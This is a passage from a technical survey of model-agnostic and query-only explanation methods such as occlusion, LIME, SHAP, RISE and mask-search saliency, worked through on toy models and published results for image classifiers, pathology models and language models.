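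Defenders of a backward rule can attach a claim to its maps afterwards, for example that blurring the brightest regions will sharply lower the class score. Binder and colleagues tested guided backpropagation this way, and it did well. But that claim is about how the network responds to edited inputs, and the backward rule is then just a way of guessing which edit to try.

Experiments on inputs also have limits. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out that evaluators can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the results depend on which ones they choose. A system can pass a statistical test for discrimination and still have biases that the test didn't reveal, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs to pass it. This is a serious problem for a claim like "this hiring system is fair", but it matters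 less for a claim about one edit to one photograph, which a single query can check.

For images, the claim "deleting the jar lowers the score" has no definite meaning until someone says what replaces the jar. Every replacement produces a picture unlike the ones the network trained on. Edits also treat pixels as independent, whereas removing a lamp from a real scene would also remove its shadow. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) attributes this independence assumption to all black-box tools.

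The case for query access comes partly from auditing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an auditor needs at least query access to the trained model, because the same training data, procedure or architecture can produce models that behave differently. An audit based on queries also carries over to a new architecture if the inputs and outputs keep the same form. Casper and colleagues reply that access to weights and gradients allows much more scrutiny. The two positions are compatible, since an auditor who has the weights can still make and check claims about inputs and outputs.

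In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) tested 15 classifiers from five families. For each classifier, they looked for minimal sets of pixels that preserve its top label when all other pixels take a baseline value. They used ReX, a tool that only queries the classifier and is based on a formal theory of causation (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024, *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*). Finding an exact minimum is intractable, so ReX approximates it. On average, the sets covered about a quarter of the picture for the Inception networks, about 15% for the ResNets, and between 5% and 9% for the ConvNeXt and EVA networks.

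The claim "these pixels are enough, with the rest at the baseline" has the same meaning for all 15 networks. Kelly and colleagues go further and interpret the sizes of these pixel sets as a measure of how concentrated a network's evidence is. They acknowledge that almost every masked picture is unlike the training data, and that the size seems to indicate how well a network handles such pictures. A network might therefore need more pixels because blank areas disrupt its classification rather than because it uses more of the object.

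### The 2016 case for model-agnostic explanation

In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued on practical grounds for treating the model as a black box. They were arguing against replacing neural networks with models simple enough to read, such as decision trees or short lists of rules, not against saliency maps.

They argue that such models are too limited for many tasks. The sentiment of a sentence, for example, depends on too many words and combinations of words for a short list of rules to capture. If the explanation is separate from the model, developers can use whatever model is most accurate, and different people can get different explanations of it. The explanation can also use units that people understand, such as words, when the model works with long lists of numbers. Developers can replace the model without teaching users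 a new kind of explanation, and can compare two very different models using the same kind of explanation.

Users of gradient maps can also choose an accurate network, so that point doesn't count against saliency maps. The arguments about switching and comparing models do, because many backward methods need new rules for a new architecture or give different maps for networks that compute the same function.

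Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin illustrate the comparison with the sentence "This is not bad." They explained two classifiers with their method LIME, which here gives each word a weight. One classifier weighed single words, and the other was a neural network that processed the whole sentence. For the network, LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad", although only the combination made the prediction positive. Using the same format for both classifiers makes them easy to compare, but it can also mislead. A reader could infer that the network would count "bad" as praise without "not", a testable prediction that is probably false.

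They also concede that explanations of individual predictions can be inconsistent, that a complex model may remain hard to understand as a whole, and that some legal or ethical settings may require an exact explanation. Later that year, in *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed judging explanations by whether people can use them to predict the model's behaviour. They distinguish how often people think they can predict it, how often those predictions are right, and how much effort predicting takes. A heat map does poorly by this standard unless someone also specifies the input edits whose effects its scores are supposed to predict.

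### Four properties that people run together

People use "model-agnostic" and "black-box" for at least four properties:

- Independence of architecture means that the method runs on any network without new rules.
- Ignorance of internals means that the definition of the explanation refers only to inputs and outputs, so networks that compute the same function get the same explanation.
- A method needs no gradients if nobody has to compute derivatives to use it.
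- A query-only method needs nothing except query access.

| Method | Any architecture | Ignores internals | No gradients | Queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | No | No | No | No |
| Attention rollout | No | No | Yes | No |
| Gradient map | Yes, if the model is differentiable | Yes | No | Only with a huge number of queries |
| Occlusion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Leaving a model's internals out of an explanation changes what the explanation means, but who can compute it depends on whether the method needs gradients or only queries. *What Pixels Are Enough?* describes its method, SEAMS, as model-agnostic, and SEAMS does run on both transformers and convolutional networks. However, it finds its maps by gradient descent, so it can't explain a decision tree or a model behind a web service.

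Query access also varies in how much of the model's output it provides. Some services return only a label. ReX needs only the top label, but occlusion needs a score for the class. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts access to the model's probabilities as a separate, stronger level.

### Explanations as predictive rules

Fong and Vedaldi formalized the argument in 2017. They distinguish what a network has learned to do from how it does it, and mainly address the first. They define an explanation as a rule that predicts the black box's response to certain inputs, and measure the rule's faithfulness by how often its predictions are wrong.

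For a classifier f that outputs +1 for robins and −1 for everything else, one rule is "f(x) = +1 exactly when x shows a robin". This rule's error is the classifier's error rate, so the rule is informative only to someone who doesn't know what the classifier is for. A more informative rule is that rotating a picture by up to θ degrees leaves the answer unchanged. If the answer changes for 30 out of 1,000 rotated pictures, the rule's error is 3%. A rule for rotations of up to 30 degrees implies the rule for up to 10, so the larger angle is more informative as long as the error stays low.

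A computer can search a set of possible rules for the best one by minimising

$$\min_{Q}\;\lambda\,\mathcal R(Q)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal L\big(Q(x_i;f),\,x_i,\,f\big)$$

where $\mathcal L$ measures the error of rule Q on picture $x_i$, and $\mathcal R$ penalises rules that are complicated or uninformative. For rotations, $\mathcal R$ could be −θ. This has the same form as training a classifier, and it has the same weakness, because a rule can fit the examples used to find it and fail on others. The measured error also depends on which pictures someone tests.

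Under this approach, a saliency map is a local rule, which covers only variations of one picture $x_0$. The gradient map fits this definition because it predicts the output after small changes to $x_0$. Fong and Vedaldi rejected the gradient map for a linear classifier and wanted rules about deleting regions instead.

### Deletion and preservation

The mask m again runs from 1 (keep the pixel) to 0 (delete it). Ideally, deleting an object would mean photographing the scene without it. Fong and Vedaldi couldn't do that, so they tried three substitutes, which were an average colour, random noise and a strong blur. Write $\Phi(x_0;m)$ for the edited picture and $f_c$ for the score of class c. The deletion objective looks for the smallest deletion that destroys the score, and the preservation objective looks for the smallest region that keeps it:

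$$m_{\text{del}}=\arg\min_m\;\lambda\lVert 1-m\rVert_1+f_c\big(\Phi(x_0;m)\big),\qquad m_{\text{pres}}=\arg\min_m\;\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1-f_c\big(\Phi(x_0;m)\big)$$

The first term adds up how much of the picture the mask deletes or keeps, and λ sets the price of each unit.

The two objectives can give different answers, as the models min(1, x₁ + x₂) and x₁x₂ show. Integrated gradients couldn't tell them apart at (1, 1). With a small λ and masks that either keep or delete each input completely, the results are:

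| At (1, 1), with 0 for a deleted input | min(1, x₁ + x₂) | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest deletion that destroys the output | Both inputs | Either input |
| Smallest set that preserves the output | Either input | Both inputs |

The masks distinguish the two models, and anyone can check each result with a query. But when either input would be a correct answer, the search returns only one. A user who saw only that mask might wrongly conclude that the other input didn't matter.

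Fong and Vedaldi look for the mask by gradient descent, normally in 300 steps. The starting point matters because both derivatives are zero at the intact input (1, 1) in the first model, so a search that began there would never start deleting. They start instead by blurring a central circle just large enough to lower the score by 99% as much as blurring the whole picture would. The evidence is then already missing, and the search can restore whatever the network doesn't need.

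### Masks that exploit the network

A mask for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph has 50,176 values. The search can adjust each one separately, so it can lower the score by drawing a pattern that disrupts the network instead of removing evidence. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it left a pole in place and put sharp marks in the sky.

The claim attached to such a mask is still true, because applying the mask does lower the score, but it describes the network's response to pictures it would almost never receive in normal use. Noise and constant colours produce such pictures more easily than blur does, because they can create sharp contrasts.

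Fong and Vedaldi added three restrictions. They shift the picture by a few pixels at random during the search, so a pattern that depends on exact alignment stops working. They also penalise differences between neighbouring mask values, a quantity called total variation, which discourages ragged shapes. Finally, they optimise a mask of only 28 by 28 values, then enlarge and smooth it. With the first two restrictions written out, the deletion objective becomes

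$$\min_m\;\lambda_1\lVert 1-m\rVert_1+\lambda_2\sum_u\lVert\nabla m(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta+\mathbb E_\tau\Big[f_c\big(\Phi(x_0(\cdot-\tau);m)\big)\Big]$$

where u runs over the positions in the mask and τ is the random shift. These restrictions build in an assumption that evidence comes in fairly large, smooth regions. A network that relied on a thin line or on scattered pixels might get a misleading mask.

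### Results on GoogLeNet

Fong and Vedaldi tested the method on GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They drew a box around the region that each saliency method highlighted, blurred the inside and measured how far the class probability fell. Their masks needed the smallest boxes on average to reduce it by 80, 90, 95 or 99%. This is good evidence that the search works, but the comparison favoured their method because the masks had been optimised to lower the same network's score by blurring. In a separate test on 5,000 pictures, simplified versions of the masks also lowered the score quickly when noise or a constant colour was used instead, so the regions also mattered without blur.

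In one photograph of a truck, contrastive excitation backpropagation highlighted the back bumper. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box based on the learned mask lowered it sharply. A viewer who took the highlighting to mean that the network needed the bumper would have been wrong, but one picture doesn't show how often such maps mislead.

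In a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask marked a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Blurring each in turn confirmed that the spoon mattered more. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the ones they examined. The blurring test shows that the network relied on the spoon in this picture, but their explanation of how it learned to do so is still a guess.

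They also used the masks to test whether an animal's eyes matter more to the network than its feet. On 3,558 pictures with marked eyes and feet, the masks gave eyes more importance on average in all 76 classes. They compared mask values and didn't blur the eyes and feet directly, so this result depends on the masks being right.

The method did much worse at pointing to objects. On about 20,000 pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, its highest-scoring point fell on the right object 37.5% of the time, against 51.0% for contrastive excitation backpropagation. Always choosing the centre of the picture scored 27.9%. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected a good result, because the deletion objective rewards finding a minimal part, or even a misleading correlation, rather than the whole object. They add that the penalties on size and roughness prevented useful masks for very small objects.

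The first reason is sound, as the horse classifier and its source tag showed, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. Sliding a blurred circle over the picture scored 45.4%, and choosing the smallest circle that strongly lowered the classifier's score still reached 42.3%. Those methods also looked for regions whose removal lowered the classifier's score, so part of the problem was the mask search itself, as Fong and Vedaldi acknowledge.

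Despite the words "black boxes" in the paper's title, the search for a mask needs the network's gradients. The method works with any differentiable architecture, and its definition ignores the network's internals. A developer with the weights could find a mask and publish it, and an outsider without access to the gradients could then confirm its effect with two queries, one for the original picture and one for the edited one.

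### Masks of a fixed size

The 2017 objective adds together a class score, an area and a measure of roughness, which have no common unit. Different values of λ₁ and λ₂ give different masks, and nothing in the method determines which is right. Fong and colleagues removed this trade-off in 2019 by fixing the mask's area and choosing only among smooth masks. For each area a, as a fraction of the picture, they look for the mask that gives the highest score:

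$$m_a=\arg\max_{\lVert m\rVert_1=a|\Omega|,\;m\in\mathcal M} f_c\big(\Phi(x_0;m)\big),\qquad a^*=\min\big\{a: f_c\big(\Phi(x_0;m_a)\big)\ge f_0\big\}$$

Here |Ω| is the number of pixels, $\mathcal M$ is the set of smooth masks and $f_0$ is the score to reach, which they usually set to the score of the unedited picture. They call the mask of area a* an extremal perturbation.

To hold the area fixed, they sort the mask values and compare them with a list of zeros followed by ones. For five pixels and a target area of 40%, that list is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). The mask (0.9, 0, 0.2, 1, 0) sorts to (0, 0, 0.2, 0.9, 1), and the squared differences add up to 0.05. A heavy penalty on this sum pushes the mask towards the target area and towards values of 0 and 1.

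An extremal mask implies that no smaller smooth mask would reach the target score. One counterexample would refute this claim, but the search can't prove it, because gradient descent may miss a better mask and because Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi tried only six areas, from 5% to 80%, in most of their experiments. In those experiments, they found the smallest of the six areas that worked.

For one picture of a porcupine, about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image, so something outside the mask must have been lowering the score. Across ImageNet's validation pictures, larger masks scored at least as high as smaller ones in 98.45% of cases, which suggests that networks mostly accumulate evidence steadily. The comparison covers only areas below a*, so a picture passes automatically if the smallest area was enough.

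With the VGG-16 network, the new masks also pointed to objects in PASCAL VOC pictures more accurately, scoring 88.0% against 86.6% for Grad-CAM and 79.9% for contrastive excitation backpropagation. With ResNet-50, the masks scored 88.9%, below Grad-CAM at 90.4% and contrastive excitation backpropagation at 90.7%. The masks are nearly binary and have no highest point, so the researchers had to add up masks of several sizes and smooth the result.

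They then applied the same search inside GoogLeNet, looking for the smallest set of middle-layer channels that preserves the class score. In one example, 25 of the 528 channels were enough. The claim that these channels are enough is still testable, but someone with only query access can't check it because it concerns the network's internals.

Optimising a separate mask for every picture is slow, so Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network to predict the mask in one step. Sarpong and Commey object that users must then verify the second network too. Users can do this one picture at a time by applying the predicted mask and checking the original network's score. This test shows whether the mask works, but not whether a smaller mask would also work.

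### Mask searches in 2026

SEAMS, the method in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, returns to the preservation objective. It optimises a mask so that the edited picture gives nearly the same output as the original, and it fills the deleted part with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the picture. The paper cautions that a selected region is sufficient only together with this filling. However, the regions remained useful when the filling changed. One test on a vision transformer kept only the highest-ranked 10% of pixels and estimated the rest from their surroundings. The average probability of the class was 74.2% with SEAMS, compared with 23.7% for extremal perturbations and 56.4% for the best rival.

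For the same class, the masks from a transformer and a convolutional network shared only 12.7% of their combined area. Masks from repeated searches on a single network with different random starts shared about 60%, so randomness in the search can't explain most of the difference. The paper concludes that the two architectures rely on different evidence. But a picture can contain several sufficient regions, and Kelly and colleagues give the example of a peacock picture with more than one. A more direct test would give each network the region the other selected.

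Other recent searches need no gradients. They divide the picture into a few dozen regions and query the model with different combinations of them. A greedy search adds whichever region helps most, then tests all remaining regions again, so the number of queries grows with the square of the number of regions. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this work by testing all regions only occasionally and concentrating on the most promising ones in between. On the image model CLIP ViT-L/14, it averaged 872 queries per picture, compared with 1,736 for the greedy search. Its insertion score, which averages the class score as regions appear in ranked order, was 0.799 instead of 0.824. On a smaller CLIP model, the score fell further, from 0.653 to 0.598.

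Both searches use an objective that combines preservation and deletion. If G(S) is the score when only the regions in S are visible and U is the set of all regions, the objective is

$$F(S)=G(S)+G(U)-G(U\setminus S)$$

Researchers had justified greedy search with a theorem that it reaches at least 63% of the best possible value for functions with diminishing returns. The PhaseWin paper proves that the theorem doesn't apply here. The definition of F implies that F(S) + F(U∖S) always equals 2G(U), so a region adds as much when it comes first as when it comes last. If F had diminishing returns, each region would have to add the same amount wherever it came in the order, and regions could never interact. Greedy search may still work well, but the usual proof doesn't show why.

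Adding the two objectives also discards information. For both min(1, x₁ + x₂) and x₁x₂ at (1, 1), F is 1 for either input alone and 2 for the two inputs together. The combined objective therefore can't distinguish these models, although the separate deletion and preservation masks did.

Someone who only wants to know which few regions support an answer may not need a ranking. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) search directly for a set of regions of fixed size. Their method, TRACE, draws random sets, keeps the highest-scoring ones and makes the regions in those sets more likely to be drawn in the next round. They applied it to models that answer questions about pictures, including cases where a model reported an object that wasn't there. Applying a single mask corrected 255 of 270 wrong answers (94.4%) from one model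 and 288 of 300 (96.0%) from another. Two methods that need access to the model's internals corrected between 68% and 73%.

These rates are strong evidence that the search finds effective edits, but weaker evidence about why the models made the mistakes, because TRACE keeps whichever mask scores best for the target answer. When a model wrongly reports an object, hiding much of the picture may be enough to make it answer "no". Showing that a particular region caused the error would also require comparing the mask with random masks of the same size.

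## Explaining a model from queries alone

A mask search such as TRACE returns one set of regions, but people usually want a score for every region, as on a saliency map. Occlusion, LIME, Shapley values and RISE are four well-known methods that produce such scores from the model's outputs alone. Each hides parts of the picture and records how the output changes. Even with no sampling error, they can give different scores for the same picture and model.

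The differences are visible in a model small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a picture has four cells, A, B, C and D. The model's score for "car" is 0.9 if A and at least one of B and C are visible, and 0.1 otherwise. A could be the body of a car, B and C its headlights, and D a patch of sky that the model ignores. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to show or hide the cells, so every calculation can be exact. N is the set of all cells, and f(S) is the score when only the cells in S are visible. For example, f({A, B}) = 0.9 and f({B, C, D}) = 0.1.

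### Occlusion

Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus carried out with a grey square, hides one region at a time:

$$o_i = f(N) - f(N\setminus\{i\})$$

It involves no random sampling and no fitting, and the score is simply the region's removal effect.

Hiding A lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.1, so A scores 0.8. Hiding B leaves A and C visible, and the output stays at 0.9, so B scores 0. C scores 0 for the same reason, and D also scores 0. All four scores are correct for single deletions, but the headlights get the same score as the sky.

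Zeiler and Fergus also compared occlusion with activity inside the network. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to covering the wheel. Strong internal activity therefore doesn't reliably show what the output depends on.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, approximate the model near one input with a model simple enough to read. For a picture, LIME works as follows:

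1. Software divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes many copies of the picture, each with a random selection of superpixels turned grey, and the model scores every copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. It picks at most K superpixels with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

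If $z_i$ is 1 when superpixel i is visible and 0 when it is grey, the fit minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\Big(f(z)-w_0-\sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2,\qquad \pi(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where D is the distance between the copy and the original. The coefficient $w_i$ estimates how much the output rises when superpixel i becomes visible, averaged over copies near the original.

For the four cells, leave out the proximity weights and the limit K, and fit all 16 masks equally. The result is

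$$-0.1 + 0.6\,z_A + 0.2\,z_B + 0.2\,z_C + 0\,z_D$$

This fit gives the right score for the intact picture, 0.9, but predicts 0.5 for A alone, where the model outputs 0.1. It accounts for 73% of the variance in the output over the 16 masks. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest telling the user how well the line fits, which would be a useful warning here.

LIME's coefficients for this picture depend heavily on σ, a setting for the proximity weights that many users never see. If σ is very small, only the intact picture and the four copies with one hidden cell carry real weight, and the coefficients become 0.8, 0, 0 and 0, the same as occlusion gives. A large σ brings them back to 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.

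LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy. For one message, the words with the largest weights included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

### Shapley values and SHAP

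Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the cells. Start with everything hidden, reveal the cells one at a time in some order, and credit each cell with the change in output when it appears. The Shapley value is a cell's average credit over all possible orders. For n cells, this equals

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

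D never changes the output, so only the order of A, B and C matters. In the order A, B, C, the output jumps by 0.8 when B appears. In the order A, C, B, it jumps when C appears. In the other four orders, it jumps when A appears. A gets 4/6 of 0.8, which is 0.533, B and C get 1/6 each, or 0.133, and D gets 0. The scores add up to 0.8, the difference between the outputs for the intact picture and the hidden one.

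Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that LIME, DeepLIFT and several other methods explain a prediction as a sum of scores for the inputs that are present. They proved that only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions: the scores add up to the output, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The unweighted fit fails the first condition when its constant must equal the output for the fully hidden picture, because its coefficients add up to 1.0 instead of 0.8.

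The proof assumes that f(S) is already defined, even for a model that can't accept an image with missing parts. In Lundberg and Lee's SHAP values, f(S) is the model's average output over all inputs that match the visible part, weighted by their probability. That average is hard to compute, so in practice Lundberg and Lee treat the hidden features as independent of the visible ones, or replace the hidden features with their average values.

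They also found a way to get Shapley values from a LIME-style fit, called Kernel SHAP. It replaces the proximity weights with

$$\pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

For four cells, a mask with one or three visible cells gets a weight of 1/4, and a mask with two gets 1/8. The intact picture and the fully hidden one get infinite weight, so the fit must match both exactly. Fitting all 16 masks gives the four cells values of 0.533, 0.133, 0.133 and 0. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which applies Kernel SHAP to models that answer questions about pictures, explains that the weights favour nearly full and nearly empty masks because these show the effect of a single player (here, a cell) most clearly.

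The choice of weights also matters outside toy examples. According to *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), replacing LIME's weights with the Shapley weights significantly changed how nonlinear effects were divided among features. For a decision tree over ten features, the regression also estimated Shapley values much more accurately than averaging over a sample of feature orders.

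### RISE

RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018, *RISE*) shows the model many randomly masked copies of a picture. A pixel's score is the average output over the copies in which that pixel is visible:

$$r_i=\mathbb E\big[f(M)\mid M_i=1\big]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{K\,\mathbb E[M_i]}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(M_k)\,M_{k,i}$$

Here $M_k$ is the k-th of K masks, and $M_{k,i}$ is its value at pixel i. Masking pixels independently could disrupt the classifier in misleading ways, so Petsiuk and colleagues draw coarse masks of 7 by 7 cells, where each cell is visible with probability one half. They smoothly enlarge each mask until it is slightly larger than the picture, then crop it at a random position. The resulting map is smooth and doesn't depend on where the grid lines fall.

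In the four-cell picture, A is visible in 8 of the 16 masks. Six of those also show B or C, so the average output is (6 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1)/8 = 0.7. Half of the masks that show B also show A, so the average for B is 0.5, and the same is true for C. Of the 8 masks that show D, 3 satisfy the model's condition, so the average is (3 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1)/8 = 0.4.

D scores 0.4 even though it has no effect, because RISE never subtracts the model's average output when D is hidden, which is also 0.4. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a RISE score as the mean prediction when a pixel is included. An irrelevant pixel therefore gets the average output over all masks, and if a model always output 0.9, every pixel would score 0.9. Someone who read the scores as measures of importance would conclude that the sky mattered more than half as much as the body of the car.

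Subtracting the average output when a cell is hidden from the average when it is visible gives 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 for A, 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for B and C, and 0 for D. These are the coefficients of the unweighted linear fit. When every cell is visible half the time, independently of the others, the RISE map is that fit with every coefficient halved and the average output added. The two maps look identical if software rescales each to run from black to white. The added 0.4 misleads only people who read the raw numbers or compare scores between pictures.

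Sampling masks at random adds noise to the map. The formula divides by the expected number of masks that show a pixel rather than the actual number, so a pixel that happens to be visible more often gets a higher score. With 100 random masks of the four-cell picture, D would outscore B about one time in ten. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that their maps are sometimes noisy, especially when objects vary in size.

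RISE works with any model that returns a number. When a ResNet-50 network identified a cow in a picture of sheep, the RISE map highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues also used RISE to explain single words in a picture's caption, based on the probability that a captioning model gave to the next word.

### Why the four calculations differ

| Cell | Occlusion | Shapley value | Unweighted linear fit | RISE |
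|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.533 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| B | 0 | 0.133 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.133 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Apart from RISE, the methods average the same quantities. For any cell there are eight ways to show or hide the other three, and in each of them revealing the cell changes the output by some amount. The methods differ in how much weight they give to each of the eight situations:

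| Other cells visible | Number of situations | Weight of each: occlusion | Shapley value | Unweighted fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Revealing B changes the output by 0.8 in only two situations, when only A is visible and when only A and D are visible. Their combined weight is 0 for occlusion, 1/6 for the Shapley value and 1/4 for the fit. Multiplying these weights by 0.8 gives 0, 0.133 and 0.2, as in the first table.

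The methods disagree because they measure different things about the same model, not because any of them is wrong. Occlusion is useful for finding out what one deletion would do, and Shapley values for dividing the whole output among the inputs. The unweighted fit is the best linear predictor of the output for a random mask, accounting for 73% of the variance. Shapley values account for 64% when used as coefficients with 0.1 as the constant.

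None of the columns contains the model's rule. A model that added 0.533 for A and 0.133 each for B and C would have the same Shapley values but would give A alone a score of 0.633. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between attribution methods to such choices and want every study to report them, including the method of hiding inputs and the perturbations sampled.

### The cost in queries

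Neural networks take a fixed amount of time per query, so the number of queries largely determines the cost. A 7 by 7 grid has 49 regions:

| Method | Queries for n regions | Queries for 49 regions |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one region at a time | n + 1 | 50 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | About 560 trillion |
| Shapley values from L random orders | L(n + 1) | 6,400 with 128 orders |
| LIME | Chosen by the user | 1,000 in Petsiuk and colleagues' tests |
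| RISE | Chosen by the user | 4,000 for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50 |

Each extra region doubles the number of queries needed for exact Shapley values but adds only one query to occlusion. Sampling avoids the doubling but introduces random error, which typically halves when the number of samples quadruples. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a paper on explaining robot-control models, tested sampling in three simulated games with known Shapley values and found an average error below 0.03 with 128 sampled orders.

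The queries can also be slow. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an Inception network. Explaining a prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 samples, took them under three seconds on a laptop. Because the masks don't depend on earlier answers, a user with enough computers can run all the queries at once.

Methods are harder to compare when they use different numbers of queries. On ResNet-50, RISE had an insertion score of 0.727, ahead of LIME at 0.694 and a sliding square at 0.662, but some of its advantage may come from extra queries. RISE used eight times as many queries as LIME. The square was 64 pixels wide and moved 8 pixels at a time, so it needed only about 441 positions.

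One way to save queries is to choose each mask based on earlier results. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the mask that should reveal most about the Shapley values. It consistently beat existing methods when few queries were allowed. It gives up some parallelism, so it makes most sense when a single query takes a lot of computation, for example when it requires retraining a model.

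Another way is to get more from each answer. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) introduces OddSHAP, which detects interactions between inputs and includes them in the fit. On problems with many inputs, it clearly outperformed the other methods that work with any budget if it had enough queries to find the interactions. On small problems it only matched the best of them, and a method with a fixed budget beat it on most of the tree-based models.

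A user who needs only a few important regions does not have to score every region. In TRACE, the search by Gu and colleagues, the number of queries is the number of rounds times the number of masks per round, however many regions the picture has. With more regions, though, the same number of queries covers a smaller share of the possible masks.

### Networks that predict masks

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, moved the cost from each explanation to a single round of training. Their mask-predicting network takes a picture and a class as input, and its training minimised

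$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{TV}(M)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{AV}(M)-\log f_c\big(\Phi(x,M)\big)+\lambda_3\,f_c\big(\Phi(x,1-M)\big)^{\lambda_4}$$

where TV measures how rough the mask is and AV is its average value. The last two terms reward a mask that keeps the class recognisable and whose removal destroys it, so the objective combines preservation and deletion. To stop the network from exploiting one kind of filling, they filled the deleted part with a blurred copy half the time and with a random colour plus noise the other half.

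At first the network masked the main object whatever class was requested, much like the backward rules that lose information about the class. Dabkowski and Gal fixed this by requesting a class that wasn't in the picture in 30% of the training cases. In those cases they applied only the penalty on area, which rewarded an empty mask.

Once trained, the masking network handled more than 100 pictures per second on a standard graphics processor and needed no access to the classifier, not even queries. But each classifier needed a new masking network, trained on 250,000 pictures with the classifier's gradients, so an outsider with only query access could not have trained one this way.

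The masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were very similar, perhaps because the two classifiers rely on the same regions. Some of the similarity could also come from the masking networks, since Dabkowski and Gal built both on the same pretrained ResNet-50 and kept its weights fixed.

### Pathology models from vendors

A hospital may be able to run a vendor's model on its microscope slides of tissue without seeing the model's weights. Some commercial tools for detecting cancer, such as Paige Prostate and Ibex Galen, have regulatory approval. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) review explanation methods for models that read such slides. They note that occlusion, RISE and LIME work on vendors' models because they need neither gradients nor weights. Most explanation methods in the field depend on the model's internals.

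Computation is a larger obstacle for tissue slides than for photographs, because a slide can contain billions of pixels and a RISE-style map takes thousands of forward passes per slide. Covering tissue with a solid colour also adds a feature that no real slide contains, which can distort the scores.

SHAP can score cells, glands or whole tissue regions instead of pixels, which leaves fewer features to score. A pathologist can compare these scores with established diagnostic criteria more easily than scores for individual pixels. The scores depend on how the software defines a cell or gland, and on which other examples supply the values for hidden features.

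Innani and colleagues also distinguish whether changing the highlighted region changes the prediction from whether the explanation makes sense to a pathologist. People tend to confuse these questions when a heat map looks convincing. Queries can answer only the first. If a model relied on a mark at the edge of the slide, changing the mark would change the prediction, but the explanation would not make sense to a pathologist.

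### Language models behind an interface

Many people use language models only through an interface that accepts text and returns text. The same approach works for these models, with words, sentences or documents in place of superpixels. The output is a long text instead of a class score, so researchers usually keep the original response fixed and measure how probable it remains when they remove parts of the prompt.

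*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) finds which sentences in a supplied document led a model to make a statement. The paper distinguishes these from sentences that support the statement, since a sentence the model misreads can cause an error without supporting it. ContextCite deletes a random selection of the sentences, half of them on average, and records the probability p of the original statement. It repeats this with other random selections and fits a LASSO regression to log(p/(1 − p)), because p must stay between 0 and 1 and a linear model's predictions may not. Each sentence's coefficient is used as its score.

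The fit needs few queries because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a 98-sentence document, whereas removing each sentence separately would have taken 98. In tests with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on three tasks, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time.

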